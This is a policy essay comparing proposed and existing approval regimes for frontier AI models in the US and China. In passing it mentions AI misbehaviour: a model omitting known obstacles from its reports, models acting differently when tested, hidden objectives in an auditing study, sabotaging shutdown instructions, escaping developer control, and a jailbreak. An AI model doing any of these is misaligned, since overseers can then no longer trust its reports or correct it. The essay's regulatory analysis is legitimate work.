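In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) use three American agencies as models for AI regulation: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for reactors. In all three industries, the company must make the case for approval, and its product stays off the market if the evidence is inconclusive. A drug company runs the clinical trials and must convince the FDA that its drug is safe and effective. An aircraft maker must show the FAA that its design meets published airworthiness standards. A company that wants to build a reactor carries the burden of proof before the NRC, which has traditionally held a hearing on a construction permit even when nobody objected.

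The three industries differ more in what happens when the regulator does not respond. Under a 1938 law, an American company could start selling a new drug sixty days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence weak and repeatedly ruled the application incomplete, which kept the company from gaining automatic permission to sell the drug. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to malformed limbs in newborns. Congress ended automatic permission in 1962 and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

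Richardson-Merrell had meanwhile given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for trials that the law barely controlled, and some American children were born with the same injuries. Since then, companies have had to notify the FDA before testing a new drug on people. At this earlier stage they still don't need explicit approval, and may begin after thirty days unless the agency stops them.

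An aircraft design or a new reactor gets no automatic permission while the regulator deliberates. The NRC took almost four years, from March 2008 to February 2012, to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. A review of the same length that began when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would end in the autumn of 2026. The rule is different for existing reactors. If the owner applies for renewal at least five years before the licence expires, the reactor may keep running until the NRC decides. Indian Point 2, north of New York City, ran for about five years past its licence's original expiry date.

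Supervision continues after approval in all three industries. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Drug companies must report side effects. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after the FDA approved it, when a trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017 and grounded it two years later, after two crashes killed 346 people. The agency had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and Boeing had not fully told it how powerful a new flight-control system had become. An AI regulator would depend on developers in the same way, because they know their models best.

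Mark and Scher would borrow from the FDA the practice of staying involved from early research to monitoring after sale, and from the NRC the requirement to build in protection against accidents, which for AI could mean cutting a model off from outside networks. They expect courts to accept approval rules in principle, even if the First Amendment protects some AI software. But they think Congress would have to pass a new law, because judges are unlikely to find so large a power in an old one. They also worry that an agency bound by ordinary rulemaking procedure would move too slowly for AI.

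### What the American proposals would require

U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had published the 2023 licensing outline, introduced a narrower bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the department asked for, including the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model). A developer that did not comply could not release the system and would owe at least $1 million a day.

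The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release, although the scheme resembles model approval. A developer complies by taking part in the testing and supplying material, so a company whose model did badly could apparently release it the next day. The department would have to give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests. "Deploy" means providing access outside the developer's custody, so the ban on deployment does not cover internal use. The duty to take part starts earlier, because the bill defines "developer" to include anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. The department could therefore see a model long before customers did. It would classify the tests, so the public would learn little about them. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing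 requirements. It would also have to develop options that include nationalisation.

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require developers to submit their most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, for testing before public release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. Congress would set a time limit, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

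Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup with the same title as the blueprint, called this "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group of testers who attack a system to find its faults. She acknowledged that it avoids putting a single government censor between a company and its customers. But the missed-deadline rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and she proposed a limited extension instead. The FDA's experience supports her, since Kelsey could hold thalidomide back only by restarting a review clock that favoured the company. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that federal testing should help prevent harm, but under its own blueprint CAISI could do so only by persuading the developer.

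Anthropic (2026) went further in the framework it published eight days later. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Each would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report. A government agency could then step in if any of these things went wrong:

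- the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that its models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic left open how far to restrain the agency. One option would require the agency to sue for these remedies, and another would bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

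Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI with cars, aviation and medicines in an accompanying essay and called for binding regulation, Quartz (2026) reported. New products in aviation and medicine need the regulator's approval before sale, whereas Anthropic's framework would let a developer release a model unless the agency stepped in. The framework requires only regular reviews, so the evaluator would not have to finish before each release.

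In October Anthropic privately offered members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the terms reported by Politico. The government could block a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened to cause over $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other department could suspend it. Anthropic had reason to care about that clause, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

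Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Of the House plans, including the discussion draft that Trahan's office summarised, only Jayapal's framework would require approval before release.

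| Proposal | Who decides | Which models | Standard | If the government does nothing | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Developer, after Energy Department tests | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Take part and supply material; no pass mark | Developer can apparently release | No clause on review |
| OpenAI blueprint, June 2026 | Developer, after CAISI tests | The most capable | Publish findings and response; no pass mark | Developer can release at the deadline | No refusal to appeal against |
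| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | An agency, relying on outside evaluators | Over 10²⁵ operations, from developers above a revenue or spending threshold | Four listed violations | Release goes ahead | Agency might have to sue; developer could appeal quickly |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce secretary | Duties depend on developer's revenue and resources | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Release goes ahead | Probably after the order, under general administrative law |
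| Jayapal framework, October 2026 | Federal government | "High-risk" systems | Government tests; pass mark not yet written | No release | Left to a future bill |
| Anthropic draft bill, October 2026 | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Frontier models | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over fifty deaths or serious injuries | Release goes ahead | Judge decides before the order |

The proposals differ in how they would have handled GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Under the Senate bill and OpenAI's blueprint, federal testers could have recorded the fault and OpenAI could have released the model anyway. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have had no grounds to go to a judge, because a model that gives incomplete reports poses no imminent risk on that scale. An official might have refused permission only under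 Jayapal's framework, on a standard that nobody has written. Hers is the only one of the six proposals that clearly meets the condition that a public decision comes before the act.

In December 2026 all six are still proposals, and federal testing remains voluntary until Congress acts. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed in June that the Senate bill had not moved since the day it was introduced and referred to the Commerce Committee. An undated draft from Senator Blackburn's office reuses the bill's section headings, so the idea may outlast the bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described Anthropic's text in November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. The bills already introduced will lapse in January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

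Some legislators prefer that the government act after an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would then let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down a system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists among the triggers a system that sabotages an instruction to shut down, and unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. This approach would not delay safe models, but some of the harm would happen before the government could act.

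### When testing first is worth the delay

Approval delays good models as well as bad ones, so whether to require it depends partly on arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *s* the chance that testing catches the danger, and *H* the harm avoided when it does. Each day of delay costs *c*, and testing takes *T* days. Tests also raise false alarms. Let *f* be the chance that they condemn a safe model, and *D* the cost of wrongly blocking one. Testing first is worth it when

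*p·s·H* > *c·T* + (1 − *p*)·*f·D*

The left side is the harm that testing is expected to prevent. The right side is the loss from waiting plus the expected loss from false alarms.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous and would cause $100 billion in harm if it were. Testing takes thirty days and each day of delay costs $10 million, so waiting costs $300 million. The tests also wrongly fail one safe model in ten, at a cost of $2 billion each time, which adds 0.98 × 0.1 × $2 billion, or $196 million. The total cost is $496 million. The expected harm, *p·H*, is $2 billion, so testing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than about a quarter of that harm.

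| Chance that tests catch the danger (*s*) | Expected harm avoided | Cost of testing first | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $496 million | −$296 million |
| 25% | $500 million | $496 million | +$4 million |
| 50% | $1,000 million | $496 million | +$504 million |
| 80% | $1,600 million | $496 million | +$1,104 million |

With these numbers, a regulator should require testing only if its tests catch at least a quarter of dangerous models. Each extra day of testing costs $10 million, so it must raise *s* by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile. If a stricter test raised *s* from 50 to 80 per cent but failed four in ten safe models instead of one in ten, the net benefit would rise only from $504 million to $516 million.

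The rule also supports the view of Anderljung and colleagues that licensing suits only the riskiest models. If the chance that a model is dangerous is 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the tests are worth requiring only if they catch almost every dangerous model. If the tests catch half, a regulator should require them when it thinks the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent.

A developer making the same calculation for itself would count all of the lost sales but only the share of the harm that it expected to pay for. If that share were a tenth, a test that caught half of dangerous models would be worth $100 million to the developer and would cost it $496 million. An honest, competent developer could therefore skip tests that the public would want.

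Applying the rule to the proposals requires two adjustments. First, *s* should include only what an official test adds to the developer's own tests. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved it, so a federal test that found the same faults would have prevented nothing. Second, the rule should account for whether anyone acts on the results. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could ignore any warning, true or false. With the invented numbers and an *s* of 50 per cent, the scheme would be worth having only if the developer heeded at least 37 per cent of warnings.

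Regulators could estimate *s* by planting faults. In a similar experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only send the model questions, without access to its weights or training data. One experiment with one planted aim is weak evidence about real dangers, but it suggests that *s* depends heavily on what testers may see. It also supports the provision in Anthropic's framework that lets the agency act when an evaluator had too little time or access.

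### Whether regulators could test for the danger

Some scholars doubt that any agency could do the testing well enough. Neel Guha and colleagues assessed licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argued that experts do not agree on how to measure qualities such as safety and trustworthiness, that it is unclear who in government should enforce the rules, and that fixed definitions could entrench existing firms. Without agreed tests, officials could not show that a decision to approve or refuse a model was sound.

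The objection applies more to some dangers than to others. Laboratories already test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Fatima Khan points out that loss of control and AI self-improvement, two of the four risks in OpenAI's blueprint, have no accepted measurement. A legislature could therefore let the regulator refuse a model over biological and cybersecurity risks now, and require only reporting on the other two until tests improve. But many supporters of approval fear loss of control most.

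Drug regulation suggests that a law can help to produce the tests it needs. In 1962 Congress required evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and the FDA did not define the phrase in detail until 1970. But researchers had been running randomised trials since the 1940s, so the agency was choosing among known methods, whereas AI regulators would have to invent more of theirs.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside parties closely monitor how developers meet them. Precise rules would follow as knowledge improved. This approach would let a regulator begin without agreed tests. It would suit ongoing supervision better than approval, because a developer seeking approval under a broad principle could not know in advance which criteria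 would decide the outcome, and members of the public contesting an approval would have the same difficulty.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raised a different problem in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Approval works when a regulator can define the product and run experiments on its likely harms. A frontier model is hard to define as a product, several companies may share responsibility for what it does, and it may cause harms that nobody has thought of. No test can cover every use of a system that can both write poems and control machinery. They did not rule out approval, and expected that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make it more practical.

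The FDA faces part of this problem, because it approves a drug for particular conditions and doctors may then prescribe it for others. An AI regulator could similarly test for a short list of dangerous abilities and leave ordinary uses alone, which is roughly what Anderljung and colleagues propose. A model that cannot help a novice make a pathogen will not do so for any customer. But users can make a model more capable after release by adding tools and instructions, and a model might behave better when it detects a test. (Hawley and Blumenthal's bill counts a system hiding its true capabilities as one kind of "scheming behavior".) The regulator would therefore have to keep monitoring models after approving them and be able to withdraw approval.

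Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks a government standard could make developers less careful. He told Reason that companies might all aim for the lowest acceptable level, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". Regulators can limit this problem by keeping companies liable for harm caused by approved products, as Anthropic's framework would. Reason also blames years of approvals and paperwork for the lack of a commercial drone industry in the United States. If so, *c·T* in the decision rule can be large enough to stop an industry from developing.

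Updates may be the main practical obstacle, since developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft. If every change needed fresh approval, releases would be constantly delayed, and developers might put off safety fixes. OpenAI's blueprint calls on policymakers to set clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but suggests none. Aviation has a shortcut for modified aircraft, which has been misused. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as an amendment to the certificate the FAA issued for the original 737 in 1967, so the aircraft did not have to meet every newer standard. A shortcut for AI would need a limit on how far many small updates could move a model from the version the regulator tested.

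## Approval regimes already operating in China and the United States

China and the United States both influence which AI models reach the public, though neither does so under a law that licenses them. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete what the rules call a "filing" before opening a chatbot to the public. In the summer of 2026, American officials settled the release terms of two companies' models, shortly after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

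### China's filing requirement

On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The CAC had published a draft in April and taken comments for a month. The draft would have required a model's output to be true and accurate, while the final text requires only effective measures to improve accuracy. The agencies also exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Companies and academics had criticised the draft on both points, so the consultation probably had some effect.

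Under Article 17, a provider must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public. A company launching its own model goes through roughly these steps:

1. It tests the service, or hires a firm to test it, against a standard written by the national cybersecurity standards committee.
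2. It sends the results to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office examines the documents and can put its own questions to the model.
4. The national CAC reviews the application, may test the model again, and grants or withholds a filing number.
5. The CAC adds the approved service to a public list, and the provider displays its filing details to users.

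A company that builds a product on a model that someone else has already filed usually needs only a simpler local registration.

The committee's standard, published in February 2024, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or split the country. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on the model, which passes if 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5 per cent limit discourages companies from passing by refusing everything.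 Staff must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 per cent of them must be acceptable. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept this approach.

These pass marks measure whether a model's answers are acceptable to the authorities, and are little guide to how much the model could help a skilled attacker. The measures also exempt internal use, so an incident like OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face would have happened outside the filing system.

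Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August. It was among the first services to clear the process. The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, of which 238 had filed that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. The official total passed 700 by the end of 2025. The measures set no deadline for the security assessment, and Chinese companies and their lawyers commonly describe a wait of several months.

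Less is known about refusals, because the CAC publishes only a list of successful applicants. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked other developers what to change and passed on its second attempt. In 2025 the same newspaper reported that an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer Apple's AI features in China had stalled at the CAC amid the trade dispute with the United States. An applicant whose application stalls has no refusal to appeal. The CAC also acts against companies that skip the process. In June 2025 it announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign whose targets included unfiled services.

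The distinction between a filing and a licence matters legally because China's Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 lets national laws and regulations of the State Council, the central government's cabinet, create licences, but does not let ministries create them by their own rules. The 2023 measures are ministry-level rules, and their Article 23 leaves any licence to higher legislation. A filing ordinarily gives the authorities a record, but here it determines whether a service may open, so the agencies have obtained most of the effect of a licence without the legislation a licence requires.

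### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Twelve days earlier he had cancelled the signing of a stronger draft that would have required a 90-day government review before release (The Next Web, *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to attack computer systems. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

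Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section, so it does not affect whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that dangerous models could go unreviewed if major developers declined to take part. The law firm Ropes & Gray expected developers to face pressure to join. It pointed out that they might not know in advance whether the secret threshold covered their model, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the threshold. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an analysis in an Indian policy newsletter, concluded that a developer can find out whether its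 model is covered only by approaching the government. He also considered that a company might stay away, assuming officials would not escalate. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department made staying away much riskier.

### The export controls on Anthropic

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get an individual licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos or Fable models. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

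Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to tell chip makers that they need a licence to sell to particular Chinese customers. The department does not publish the letters, and no previously known letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

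Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found both uses novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given it power over remote access. The rule on military intelligence applies to named countries, yet the letter applied everywhere. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities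 gave the department a factual basis for its concern.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. It said the method consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that rival models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases. It also said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and technically grounded.

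Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to have the letter set aside, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Such suits are difficult because the 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to take public comments and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. A challenger has to show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

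On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which probably left little for the Legion suit to stop. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the department had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter described by DW. The public never learned what level of risk the models had to fall below.

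### The staggered launch of GPT-5.6

While those controls were in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it announced a limited preview in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It explained that the government had requested the limit and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

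CAISI tested the model over the following days, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

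OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership. Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026) reports that a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official was right that no statute obliged OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI made its choice two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models off the market.

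### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials sixty days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline but refused to describe the result, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Its staff went through the text with invited companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part would receive the details. Those at the meeting agreed to this arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

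Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) reports parts of the framework, as described by people briefed on the text. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model and log who uses it. Officials from several offices share the review, so no single agency is responsible for the outcome. The framework excludes open models, which is hard to justify on security grounds alone, because an open release is irreversible.

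On the day the White House announced the framework, five Democratic senators sent the administration the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (U.S. Senate, 2026), asking for the standards, legal authority and appeal process behind restrictions on AI models. They also asked what authority officials relied on when they pressed a company to change a model and raised the prospect of export controls if it refused. The senators supported strong action against dangerous models but warned that unpredictable decisions would push customers towards Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after Anthropic switched off its models.

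*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called in September for the framework to be published. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026) for the legal site Lawfare. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill in November to make NSA review compulsory, one of several bills that would replace the present practice. The administration has meanwhile continued to work through agreements with companies. On 3 December it and the six signatories of the White House accord set dates for the companies to hire outside auditors and convene board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

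### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

Conner made the fullest case that the government now licenses AI models in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by a left-leaning think tank. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Congress never granted that power. The export controls on Anthropic act as an implicit threat behind every later request, so a company that agrees to a "voluntary" review has not chosen freely. Because the rules are secret, a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether security was the reason. (Broadcasters have long experience of political pressure exerted through licences.)

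Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

The administration's case rests on the text of the order, security and speed. Under the order, companies may decline the review without penalty, and the president had rejected a draft that would have compelled them to take part. A public benchmark for hacking ability might show an adversary which capabilities worry American officials, or help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold. If a model's safeguards have failed, a department that must first hold a hearing may not act until attackers have already used the model.

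These arguments justify some secrecy and an emergency power, but they don't explain why the government has withheld parts of the framework that have little to do with hacking techniques, such as who makes the final decision, how a company can contest it and how officials choose trusted partners. An emergency doesn't explain the GPT-5.6 request either, since OpenAI had not yet released the model and a regulator with published rules could have reviewed it in the same thirteen days.

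The evidence for a standing licensing system is still thin. It consists mainly of two cases in one summer, each of which ended within three weeks, and an unpublished document. A company may well have privately refused a request since then without consequences. "De facto licensing" accurately describes what happened to OpenAI in June and July, but outsiders cannot tell how often it has happened since.

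### Presidential regulation

Before any of this happened, the law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman had described the general pattern in *Presidential Regulation* (2025). They use the term for cases in which a president relies on his own powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not explicitly contemplate. They distinguish this from the ordinary practice of directing how an agency uses its powers. They argue that presidential regulation rests on powers that the Constitution or Congress gives the president directly. Courts review it less strictly than agency action, especially where foreign affairs or national security are involved, and the president can skip procedures that bind agencies, including public comment on new rules.

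Meyer and Sitaraman give examples of presidential regulation from both parties, including one on AI. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to require reports from developers of powerful models. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Meyer and Sitaraman think presidential regulation has spread because Congress is deadlocked, theories of presidential power have broadened, and courts have become tougher on agencies while still deferring to presidents on foreign affairs. They conclude that presidential regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

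In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) apply the term to the June actions and stress that informal negotiations ended both restrictions. The term fits imperfectly, because Lutnick's letter was an agency's order under a statute and the request to OpenAI was not a legal command. But the letter had the features that worry Meyer and Sitaraman, because the export control statute exempts the department from public comment requirements and most court review.

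Meyer and Sitaraman reject the argument that a president has a mandate because the whole country elected him. Legislation requires a compromise among representatives from many places, and agencies must hear the people a rule affects. A president acting alone chooses whom to consult, as Richard Murphy noted in his Jotwell review. For the August framework, the administration consulted the developers it had invited.

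### The two systems against the four conditions

| Condition | China's filing | Export controls on Anthropic | Request on GPT-5.6 | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute grants the authority | Ministry-level rules under general laws | Yes, but stretched to a new use | None claimed | Executive order only |
| Decision before the act | Yes for public launch; training and internal use exempt | No, after release | Yes for general release | Yes, if the developer takes part |
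| Published standards, chance to be heard | Published standards and consultation on the rules; no hearing on each model | No | No | No |
| Review and reversal | Courts in principle, little sign of it in practice | Outside ordinary court review; Commerce reversed itself | No formal decision to challenge | Order creates no enforceable rights |

On paper, China does better than the United States on the third condition, because developers there can read the pass mark and the public can look up which services have passed. But the published standard protects the state from criticism as much as it protects users from harm, and a citizen who thinks chatbots should be free to discuss a banned subject has no forum to argue for that. People gain a say in a published standard only if they can get it changed.

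The first condition also means less in China, where citizens cannot freely choose their national legislators. If the National People's Congress enacted the filing rules, the system would gain legal authority, but the public would gain very little control over it.

American voters have that choice, and they may have begun to use it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a November NBC exit poll found AI and data centres weighed heavily on the choice of more than half of voters. But those voters could not judge the August framework, because the White House had not let them read it.

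## Private verifiers and industry bodies under public supervision

Many of the people who can test a frontier model properly work for the companies that build them. The government's testing unit, CAISI, has struggled to keep a director. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned from the post in July 2026 after about three months. Some legislators and executives therefore want private specialists to do the checking under public supervision. The legislature would set the goal, an official would license the specialists or approve their rules, and the government would keep the power to step in. American power companies and stockbrokers have long worked under versions of this arrangement.

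### The FRONTIER Act

An independent verification organisation is a private, government-licensed body that checks a developer's safety practices. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire one. Its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, drew the bill from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*).

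| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
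| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The figures include affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly fall into the top tier. Because the higher tiers also depend on revenue, a developer that sells nothing would never have to hire a verifier.

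A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license and oversee the verifiers. This official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and, after taking public comments, to write the licensing rules. The under secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, releasing companies from their duties, but apparently could not lower them. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, who would therefore depend on a member of the president's cabinet.

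The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures at least fifty people or destroys $1 billion of property. A specialist firm may be good at estimating how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but it has no special competence to decide how much public benefit would justify that danger. Congress could keep that decision for itself by setting a maximum tolerable risk and having the verifier only measure whether a model exceeds it.

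If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer may demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and may then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

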